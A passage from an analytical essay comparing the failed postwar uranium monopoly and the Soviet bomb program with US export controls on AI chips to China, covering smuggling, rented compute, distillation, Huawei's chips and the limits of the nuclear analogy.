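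Yuli Khariton and Isaak Kikoin, two of the physicists, went looking for more uranium. A bookkeeper at a Berlin factory pointed them to a building where people had experimented with it. Records there showed that a company called Rohes had shipped several hundred tonnes, but not where it had gone. The physicists had Soviet counter-intelligence arrest one of the company's managers, who said under interrogation that the uranium was in a town called Neustadt. About twenty German towns had that name, ten of them in the Soviet zone. Khariton and Kikoin visited nine without success. In the tenth, Neustadt am Glewe, they found more than 100 tonnes of uranium oxide at a tannery.

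Kurchatov reported in 1946 that the teams had brought back a total of 300 tonnes of uranium oxide and other uranium compounds. So by the time Groves wrote his letter, the Soviet Union had about three times his minimum working stock. According to Khariton, Kurchatov believed that the German uranium had saved the Soviet project a year.

Oleynikov concludes that the uranium from Germany was enough to start both the first Soviet reactor, F-1, and the first plutonium production reactor, built in the Urals in 1948. He gives their uranium loads as 46 and 150 tonnes. His conclusion is plausible if most of the 300 tonnes was oxide. Pure oxide would have contained about 254 tonnes of uranium, 58 tonnes more than the two loads combined, to cover losses in refining and manufacturing.

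The Soviets also needed people who could turn oxide into metal. They took Nikolaus Riehl, who had supervised Auer's uranium production, to the Soviet Union with his staff and put them to work at Elektrostal, east of Moscow.

### The mines in Europe and Central Asia

Captured uranium oxide was enough to start a weapons program, but building an arsenal required mines. The closest were at Joachimsthal (Jáchymov in Czech). *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, Lowenhaupt's CIA account, says British intelligence learned in 1946 that a 10-ton rail wagon of ore was leaving there for Elektrostal every ten days. That is about 365 tonnes a year.

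East Germany had far more uranium. The Soviet-run company Wismut mined it in the Ore Mountains from 1947, and by 1990 had produced 230,400 tonnes, about 30 times as much as the Manhattan District had acquired from all its sources. Wismut produced most of this long after the first Soviet bomb, but the total shows how much uranium the 1945 survey had missed near one of the best-known mines in the world.

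In Central Asia, the Soviets worked poor ore on a scale no private company would have considered. In 1945 they founded a processing combine at Leninabad in Tajikistan, and by 1953 it was handling up to a million tonnes of ore a year. Even at 0.03% oxide, that much ore would have supplied 300 tonnes of oxide annually. Some deposits were so remote that workers first had to build roads and other facilities. Prisoners did some of the work.

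The Soviet secret police could force people to mine uranium, but they could not force geologists to discover new deposits. In 1949 and 1950 they arrested a group of geologists and accused them of hiding deposits in Siberia. The geologists received sentences of 10 to 25 years in labour camps, but the authorities cleared them in 1954 for lack of evidence.

Western intelligence noticed that the Soviet program was growing. The British learned that a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in East Germany, had orders to make 30 tonnes of very pure calcium a month, enough to produce 60 tonnes of uranium metal. At that rate, the Soviets could make the metal for their first production reactor in two and a half months. The CIA then obtained a shipping document for three wagonloads of calcium bound for Elektrostal. Lowenhaupt writes that analysts had to conclude from this that the Soviets were at least trying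 to build a large plutonium reactor. The analysts still underestimated how much plutonium the Soviets had already made.

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a plutonium weapon. President Truman announced the test on 23 September, to general surprise.

### Why the monopoly estimate was wrong

The survey's headline figure counted only uranium from known, rich deposits that companies could mine at a commercial cost. Each of these limits made the Soviet position look worse than it was. Uranium is fairly common, and people had believed it was rare because few had looked for it. Poor ore was also usable, as the Army had shown in Colorado. And the Soviet government could exceed commercial costs because it was willing to use prisoners and take resources from civilians who had very little.

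Groves had most of the information he needed to see this. He wrote in his letter that the Soviet Union and Argentina held nearly two-thirds of the large, low-grade deposits that a government could work if it ignored cost. But he expected that working them would take ten years or more, and treated it as a remote possibility even though the Soviets had already put prisoners to work in uranium mines. He also overlooked the territory the Soviet Union had just occupied.

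### How much the shortage delayed the Soviet bomb

The best defence of the Trust is that it could be useful by delaying the Soviet Union, even without stopping it. Gordin lists the uranium shortage among the things that slowed the Soviets most, and Mellor writes that it held up the project in the first few years after the war. The dates suggest that the shortage delayed the first bomb by a fairly short time.

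Once the Soviets had a working reactor, a shortage of ore clearly did not make them much slower than the Americans. The United States took 31 months from its first reactor in December 1942 to its first test in July 1945, and the Soviet Union took 32 months from its first reactor, F-1, in December 1946 to its first test in August 1949. The Soviets might have gone faster with more ore, because spies had given them American designs.

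The shortage probably did more harm before that. In May 1945 Kurchatov did not have enough uranium to build a reactor. But Stalin did not give the project top priority until August 1945, after Hiroshima, and by then Kurchatov's teams had found several times as much uranium as F-1 needed. It still took 16 months to get F-1 working, so refining and construction probably determined the schedule. With enough uranium from 1943, the Soviets might have built a reactor during the war, but their laboratory was small and the army needed almost everything else.

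The shortage therefore probably delayed the first Soviet bomb by no more than about a year. The Trust was responsible for only part of that delay, since Soviet scientists were short of uranium long before 1944. If Kurchatov was right about the value of the German uranium, keeping all of it from him would have delayed the bomb by another year, until about August 1950. That would still have been earlier than Szilard, or Bethe and Seitz, had forecast.

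The shortage could have limited the number of Soviet bombs for longer. At the Hanford yield, the 150 tonnes in the first production reactor would have made enough plutonium for about six bombs. After that the Soviets needed fresh uranium, and the thousand tonnes of ore and compounds that the Americans had removed from Stassfurt would have been very useful. An undated intelligence survey published by History Commons describes the extent to which a lack of uranium might limit Soviet bomb production as unknown. Its estimates of the world's reserves had also just changed greatly.

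## Control of advanced AI chips and what it has done so far

The Combined Development Trust could not keep uranium from the Soviet Union for long. The United States now restricts exports of AI chips to limit China's compute, the processing capacity for training and running AI models. China has far less compute than the United States, and its leading chip company, Huawei, probably adds less than 1% as much compute each year as the American company Nvidia. But by one estimate, smuggled and rented chips provide almost half of China's AI compute. Washington has also repeatedly changed its mind about what China may buy.

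### From a design to a finished chip

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and training or running it means multiplying those numbers many trillions of times. AI chips do thousands of these multiplications at once. Nvidia designs most of the AI chips on the market but has no chip factories. It sends its designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for other firms.

TSMC prints the design onto a disc of silicon by lithography. A machine projects a pattern of light onto the disc's light-sensitive coating, and other machines then etch away or add material where the light fell. The factory repeats this dozens of times to build the chip in layers. Shorter wavelengths of light can produce finer patterns, which fit more transistors into the same area.

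Older lithography machines use ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The newest use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, at 13.5 nanometres, which they produce by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China.

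SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, gets around this by exposing the same layer several times with older machines. But each extra exposure takes time and adds errors, so fewer of the finished chips work.

An AI chip also needs very fast memory, or it spends much of its time waiting for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips joined by thousands of tiny vertical connections and placed right beside the processor, and three companies make nearly all of it.

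The market shares here are approximate figures for 2025.

| Stage | Leading supplier | Share | Main alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design of AI chips for sale | Nvidia (United States) | 80–90% | AMD; Google and Amazon design chips mostly for their own data centres |
| Contract manufacture of all kinds of chips | TSMC (Taiwan) | 70% | Samsung, SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix (South Korea) | 55–60% | Samsung, Micron |
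| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | none |

The 70% figure for TSMC understates its position, because the company makes nearly all of the leading AI chips. Every stage in the table is a chokepoint to some degree, but EUV lithography is the clearest.

Three of the four leading suppliers are not American. The United States can still restrict their sales because its export law covers many foreign products made with American technology. TSMC's factories rely on American equipment, and ASML's machines contain American parts.

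### Which chips China could buy

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the export rules. It issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, computers containing them, and equipment for making the chips (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023).

BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The 2022 limit was 4,800, but it applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia therefore sold China the H800, which calculates as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly.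 The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test, which ended sales of the H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has 15% of the H100's processing performance but slightly faster memory. That makes it much better at running models than at training them.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Memory speed (terabytes a second) | Sales to China |
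|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 3.35 | banned since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 3.35 | allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | 4.0 | allowed until April 2025, and again from July 2025 with a licence |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4.8 | allowed since December 2025 with a licence |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8.0 | never allowed |

In December 2024 the Biden administration extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment, in BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). In January 2025, days before leaving office, it published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere. The Trump administration never enforced it.

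The Trump administration's policy on chip sales to China has changed more than once. In April 2025 it stopped sales of Nvidia's H20. GamesBeat's *Nvidia CEO takes a shot at U.S. policy* quotes the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, saying that this closed a $50 billion market to American companies and left Nvidia with a multibillion-dollar loss on chips it could not sell elsewhere. The administration allowed sales of the H20 again in July, and in December it allowed sales of the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's processing performance.

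BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into effect in January 2026. BIS used to refuse licences by default, but now considers each application on its merits. The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000, which includes the H200 but excludes Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200. Sales to China may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), from the California think tank IST, points out that the government has still not settled what it wants the controls to achieve or how to measure success.

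The Chinese government then held up the chips, and only in August 2026 did it begin to let in H200s, case by case. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries. Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China.

*U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that BIS approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November, less than 5% of the approved number.

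On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips. It had sold $2.4 billion worth, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If that all paid for 40,000 chips, they cost $60,000 each, roughly twice the usual price of an H200. Either Grunewald's estimate is low or many of the chips went to Chinese companies' data centres abroad. Betz (2026) adds in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that Nvidia's next quarterly forecast includes no data centre revenue from China.

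### How far behind China is

Researchers compare chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines this as dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. The measure is rough because it ignores memory, the connections between chips and software quality.

One of China's largest AI data centres is Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres through satellite images and company documents, estimates in *Huawei Horinger* (2026) that the site holds 81,000 H100-equivalents and cost $6.4 billion. In November 2026 Epoch put Horinger's capacity at about 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which would therefore hold nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Horinger's chips and other computing equipment use 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts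 per H100-equivalent, compared with about 1.3 kilowatts for an actual H100 and its share of the server. China has plenty of electricity, so the supply of chips limits it more than their power use does.

Epoch AI counted allegations that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled or gone missing by the end of 2025, and says this is a quarter of what China had legally imported or made itself. That implies China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and domestic production, or 1.5 million in all if the allegations are right. One American data centre now has more than three-quarters as much computing power as that total, although China has added chips since.

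*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of the world's AI compute in September 2025 at more than 70%. This share includes compute that American companies rent to Chinese customers.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably provide almost half of China's AI compute. Smuggling was already illegal, but renting remote access to chips was mostly legal until November 2026. For example, a Chinese company could rent any number of Nvidia chips in Malaysia as long as their owner was not headquartered in China.

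The Singaporean company Megaspeed is suspected of doing both. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. When Nvidia checked on the chips at the American government's request, it found about 86,000 and could not locate the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had identified substantially all of them after visiting more warehouses. But Nvidia had told officials that it visited eight data centre operators, and two of those operators said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

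In another case, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro in March 2026 with smuggling servers to China. A Bangkok company reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth. Grunewald notes that these servers would need more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity and all of Thailand has only a few hundred, so it is hard to believe they stayed there. According to Chinese financing documents, Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents.

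Estimates of how many restricted chips have reached China vary widely. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, say that the restricted Nvidia chips now there need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. At 1.3 kilowatts each, that would be more than a million H100s, over three times Epoch's count of allegations a year earlier.

Part of their evidence is public. By value, China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Taiwan records where a shipment goes first, while China records where the goods were made, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in the Chinese figures. Many of these servers are ordinary models that anyone may sell to China. But the average price of those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia rose sharply in 2026, to between $350,000 and $450,000, and only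 AI servers cost that much.

Nanos and colleagues value the suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 for an eight-chip server, that would buy about 220,000 chips. The public data therefore supports the claim of smuggling on a very large scale, but the 1.5-gigawatt figure depends mostly on their private supply-chain data.

The government has relied on companies to check their own customers, and chips have kept reaching China through front companies (Fortune, 2026). Sellers have little reason to check closely. In most of Grunewald's cases, a little-known company ordered and received far more chips than its business seemed to need.

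### The rule of November 2026

In August 2026 BIS was studying how Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips abroad. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the review to Kimi K3, a Moonshot model that had drawn attention to the practice. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) notes that the Commerce Department announced its new rule late in the year.

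BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know will provide a "significant" amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS will consider applications case by case.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million. That equals about 760 H100s, at 15,800 each, or less than 1% of what Horinger holds. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading a customer's chips over several sites. Operators that already supply Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

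The rule also requires licences for all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers smuggling especially likely. American companies' data centres in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. The rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

Two gaps in the controls could matter. The licence requirement for rented compute does not cover commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users. ByteDance and Alibaba need a lot of compute for these, and the same chips can train AI models, so BIS will have to rely on data centres to report honestly what their customers do. Nanos and colleagues also point out that Chinese companies may still build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad.

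The first effects came quickly. According to Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and banks have paused loans for related projects. If rented chips are a large part of China's compute, this rule could reduce its supply more than any earlier one.

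### Huawei's chips and Chinese lithography

Huawei designs the Ascend line of AI chips and now relies mainly on SMIC to make them. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and gets nearly three times as much compute from each gigabyte. Together, these estimates imply that Nvidia is producing about 200 times as much compute, so Huawei's output is roughly half a percent of Nvidia's.

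Epoch expects Chinese memory production to grow enough by 2028 that Nvidia will have only 11 times as much memory as Huawei. But Nvidia should by then get nine times as much compute as Huawei from each gigabyte, which would leave Huawei with about 1% of Nvidia's computing output. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply that year, it would reach only 11%. Memory is the main constraint on Huawei today, but by 2028 the weakness of its chips will matter more.

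That weakness comes largely from SMIC's lack of EUV machines. In the long term, Huawei plans to stack transistors in layers instead of making them smaller. It calls this LogicFolding, and the first Ascend chip to use it is due in 2030.

China is also trying to build its own EUV machine. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year with help from former ASML engineers. The prototype filled almost an entire factory floor and produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took nearly two decades to get from its first prototype to commercial production, though China already knows which approach works.

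Progress with software has been much faster. Nearly all AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the Chinese alternatives as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips when they can get them. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026), who tested one of Huawei's newest chips, consider its software already mature. They explain that Huawei has no leading AI laboratory to prove its chips on and that DeepSeek cannot buy as much compute as it needs, so each has good reason to help the other. They expect DeepSeek to use mainly Huawei's chips and software by 2027 or 2028.

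On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend chips, as TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports. DeepSeek said the chips were already handling heavy user traffic. According to TMTPost's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码*, the average input is 98,000 tokens (word fragments) long, but the system typically starts replying in 0.28 seconds and then produces 138 tokens a second. At off-peak prices, each chip brings in 118 yuan (about $17) an hour.

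These figures show that Huawei's chips can run a good model quickly and at commercial prices. Training a leading model is harder, because tens of thousands of chips may have to work together for months. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips as only beginning to power training runs. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. If Meituan is right, China can already train large models without Nvidia, but the 50,000 chips would have to come from a very small national supply.

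### Distillation

The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only months, which is surprising if China has so much less compute. One possible reason is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, which export controls on chips do not prevent. The stronger model's developer has already done the computing needed to discover good answers, and learning from those answers takes much less.

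The Next Web reported that on 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July.

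It is not clear how much of the narrowing gap distillation explains. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. American officials have an interest in the first explanation, because it suggests that the chip controls would be working well if Chinese companies did not copy. But rented and smuggled chips must explain a good deal too. Distillation cannot easily put the copier ahead, since it requires a better model to copy.

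### China's controls on minerals

China has responded by restricting minerals that other countries depend on. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals essential for strong magnets, and produces nearly all of its gallium and more than half of its germanium. AI chips consist mainly of silicon, so losing these minerals would not stop Nvidia from supplying them. But manufacturers need gallium for radar and power electronics, germanium for infrared cameras and optical fibre, and rare earths for electric motors and missiles.

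In August 2023 China began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium. On 3 December 2024, a day after BIS announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory, China banned sales of both metals to the United States. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, it began requiring licences to export seven rare earths. Carmakers began to run out of rare-earth magnets within weeks, and Ford shut a factory in Chicago for a week in May.

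Rare earths gave China a way to bargain over chips. According to Geopolitechs' *China’s Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift*, the American treasury and commerce secretaries both said publicly that allowing H20 sales to China in July 2025 was part of wider talks on rare earths.

A similar exchange followed that autumn. In September BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by those companies. In October China announced that even foreign manufacturers would need its permission to export some products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. After Presidents Trump and Xi met at the end of the month, BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended the American rule for a year, and China did the same with its October rules and its ban on gallium and germanium sales. China had used mineral controls to get one American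 export rule suspended and to help reverse another.

### Have the controls held China back or pushed it forward?

Supporters of the controls point to the gap between Chinese and American chip production. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's. The paper also calculates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would have given it more compute than it could make domestically until 2028 or 2029. Those chips would have tripled China's stock of roughly 1.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

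Chinese developers seem to agree that they are short of chips. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reports that Chinese technology leaders played down the idea that they were about to overtake the United States. Smuggling is also good evidence of a shortage, since companies would not pay middlemen and risk prosecution for chips they did not need.

Huang, the best-known critic of the controls, says in Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025) that they cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95% to 50%. He argues that China will develop AI with or without American chips, so refusing to sell them only gives Huawei customers and money. DeepSeek's work on Ascend software fits this argument well, because DeepSeek would have had much less reason to do it if it could have bought all the Nvidia chips it wanted.

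Nvidia's market share in China is weaker evidence, because it doesn't measure China's total supply of chips. That share can fall to zero while Chinese developers become shorter of compute. Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, also objects that Nvidia cannot make enough chips for everyone, so each chip it sells to China leaves an American company with one fewer. Huang has a commercial interest in selling to both countries.

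The two sides disagree most about what China would do if it could buy American chips freely. Huang assumes that it would buy them and remain dependent on them. But China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the controls. When Washington offered the H200, Beijing delayed it for months and then let in only a small number. Of the Nvidia chip types that BIS was willing to license, the Chinese government probably kept out more chips in 2026 than the American government did. Selling more chips would therefore not have kept China dependent on Nvidia for long. However, Beijing may have become so wary only because the United States had cut off supplies before.

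Both sides are probably partly right. The controls have kept a large amount of compute out of China, and they have also made Chinese companies work harder on replacements. So far the replacements have fallen far short of making up for the lost compute, because developers can write software for new chips in months, but factories and lithography machines take years to build. Controls on chipmaking equipment and memory have probably done the American side more lasting good than controls on finished chips, because smugglers can carry chips and Chinese companies can rent them, while an EUV lithography machine would be much harder to rent.

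## How far AI chips resemble uranium and heavy water

AI chips resemble heavy water more closely than uranium, because chips and heavy water are manufactured goods that very few plants could make when governments began to care about them. But the 1940s had no equivalent to renting chips in another country or copying a trained model. The compute needed to reach a given level of AI also falls every year, so a chip shortage delays a rival for less time than one would expect from its size.

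### The published comparisons

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) made the best-known early case for governing AI through its chips. It gave four reasons. Compute is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up their speeds. Finally, a few companies dominate its supply. Data and algorithms have all four properties to a lesser degree, since anyone can copy them once they are public.

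"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence", by Sastry and colleagues, compares compute with uranium in an appendix. Enrichment plants turn uranium into fuel or weapons material, and developers use chips to turn data into models. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy is loose, because chips do the processing, while uranium is the material being processed. A chip is more like a centrifuge, which enriches uranium, and a data centre is more like an enrichment plant. If so, the closest wartime parallel to a chip shortage is the limited capacity of American enrichment plants in 1945, rather than a shortage of ore.

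A writer in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) agreed that bombs and AI models both need finite physical inputs, but judged them more different than alike. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) goes further, arguing that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, that no AI input is as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium, and that the value of AI rises gradually, whereas a country either has a bomb or doesn't. The argument about inputs is fair for plutonium and enriched uranium, which few countries can make, but weaker for uranium ore, because the Anglo-American attempt to monopolise it failed within five years.

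In January 2026, as Washington moved to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a much blunter comparison. He called the sales "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) gives a fuller version, in which the seller boasts that Boeing made the casings. Amodei was apparently mocking the idea that sales to a rival are good for America if the product is American.

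Jensen Huang of Nvidia called the comparison "lunacy" on the Dwarkesh Podcast that April. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, then tried a milder version, suggesting that compute, like enriched uranium, has peaceful uses but should not be sent to a rival. Huang rejected that too, saying "it's a chip that they can make themselves", and added that the same logic would apply to ordinary processors, memory and even electricity. Patel replied that the United States does control the equipment for making the most advanced memory. At Stanford in May, Huang called the nuclear comparison "stupid", according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*.

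Amodei, like Huang, has a commercial interest in the question, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers. Huang is right that a chip is not a weapon, but this does not refute Patel's version of the analogy. Huang's better argument is that China can make its own chips, but the strength of that argument depends on how many China can make and how soon.

### Supply, substitutes and time

| | Uranium, 1940s | Heavy water, 1940s | AI chips, 2026 |
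|---|---|---|---|
| Main source | Congo (68% of the Manhattan District's oxide) | Vemork (almost the whole supply in 1940) | TSMC, using ASML's machines |
| Substitutes | none | graphite | more of a slower chip, or better training methods |
| Time to create a new source | about 3 years (Eldorado) | about 2 years and 4 months (Trail, to full output) | nearly 20 years (ASML's EUV machines) |
| Value of an old stock | unchanged | unchanged if kept pure | falls as better chips appear |
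| Main civilian use | glazes and coloured glass | research | AI services |

The uranium monopoly failed partly because the world had far more uranium than Groves's survey had found, whereas there is no undiscovered supply of lithography machines. It also failed because the Soviet government was willing to process poor ore. China is similarly using older lithography machines, even though each working chip costs more to make with them.

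Huang makes a similar argument about finished chips, saying that China has enough electricity to connect four or ten times as many slow ones. This works only if China can get that many slow chips. The Soviet Union could get more uranium by sending more prisoners to dig, but Huawei is short of both high-bandwidth memory and good processors, and cheap electricity doesn't provide either.

Vemork is the closest parallel to ASML, as a single source that the buyer could not quickly copy. But Germany depended on Vemork partly because it had given up on graphite, and China has not given up on any comparable alternative. DeepSeek's work on software for Huawei's chips is more like the American work on graphite, in which engineers improved an inferior material until it was good enough.

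ASML's machines would also take far longer to replace than anything in the wartime cases. In *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) notes that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature.

A partial shortage also has different effects. Half the heavy water for a reactor was no use for making plutonium, but a developer with half the compute it wants can still train a somewhat weaker model or run fewer copies. Huang says China passed the threshold of compute needed for dangerous uses long ago, so further denial achieves little. Patel says there is no such threshold and every additional chip helps. Patel's view better fits how AI developers use compute, but it also means that chip controls can't cause the complete failure that a shortage of heavy water could.

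### Detection, storage and civilian use

Large data centres are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues calculate that 20,000 H100s need more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling and networking. The computing equipment at Huawei's Horinger site uses more power than the Vemork station could produce. Analysts can find them from satellite images and power supplies, much as the CIA inferred the existence of a Soviet reactor from shipments of calcium. But a developer could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and a photograph of the building does not show which models run inside.

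Individual chips are much harder to track than uranium. Uranium is radioactive, so inspectors can detect it at a border, while chips emit no radiation. Smugglers would also have had to move uranium by the tonne, whereas a few crates of AI servers are worth millions of dollars and look like ordinary computer equipment. None of the wartime programs depended on smuggling to the extent that Chinese AI companies seem to. Barnett suggests building location tracking into new chips, so that they work only if their location can be verified. That would make chips easier to control than ore in this respect, if engineers can make the tracking hard to disable.

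Sengier's ore sat on Staten Island for two years without becoming less useful. A stockpile of AI chips would hold its value less well. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of AI development, assumes that the world's installed compute doubles every six months. At that rate, a stock that began as a tenth of the world's compute would be a fortieth of it a year later. The chips would still run as fast as before, and Huang says developers trained most of today's models on the generation that includes the H100. Stored chips lose value mainly because competitors get more and better ones.

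A country trying to keep up therefore needs a continuing supply, so controls on chipmaking equipment are similar to the American bombing of Vemork, which ended production there. Seizing a shipment of smuggled chips is more like sinking the ferry *Hydro*, because it removes only one delivery and another may already be on its way.

The analogy is weakest on civilian demand. Uranium had so few other buyers in the 1940s that two governments could try to buy up the world's supply. Companies everywhere want AI chips, so no government could do the same with them. The US government instead has to stop its own companies from selling them.

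Civilian uses also give buyers a more believable explanation than Japan's story about butanol. A Chinese company that says it needs chips to recommend videos may well be telling the truth when it buys them.

### Renting chips and copying models

No wartime case resembles renting compute. The closest is probably the Canadian refinery at Port Hope, which processed American-owned ore, but somebody had to ship the ore there and the oxide back. A Chinese developer can send its data to Malaysia by cable and receive a trained model the same way, without a chip entering China.

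Renting does give the controlling country one advantage, because the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer at once, whereas nobody could recall ore after delivering it. Barnett therefore recommends steering small buyers towards rented compute, which keeps the chips in a few large places that governments can watch. The American rule of November 2026 restricts rentals by Chinese companies, so it conflicts with this approach unless the government can check who the customers are and what they run.

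A bigger problem is that trained models can be copied. Soviet spies obtained American bomb designs, but the Soviet Union still needed reactors, chemical plants and about 200 tonnes of uranium to use them. Someone who steals a trained model has the finished product. Barnett writes that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but can run on a cluster of a few. The files for the largest open models take up about one terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive. Sastry and colleagues call this a significant limit of the nuclear analogy, since the spread of nuclear weapons has no equivalent to the release of a model. Chip controls can slow a rival's training but do very little to stop it from running a model it already has.

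### How long a tenfold shortage lasts

Suppose that a leading developer trains a model with an amount of compute *C*, and that a rival has *k* times less. Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for the same capability by a factor *r* each year, so after *t* years the rival needs only *C*/*r*^*t*. It can train an equally good model once that equals the *C*/*k* it has, which gives

*t* = ln(*k*) / ln(*r*)

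The length of a chip shortage grows with the logarithm of its size, so a hundredfold shortage lasts only twice as long as a tenfold one. No wartime shortage shrank this way. German physicists saved some uranium by using cubes instead of plates, but they could not go below the minimum set by physics.

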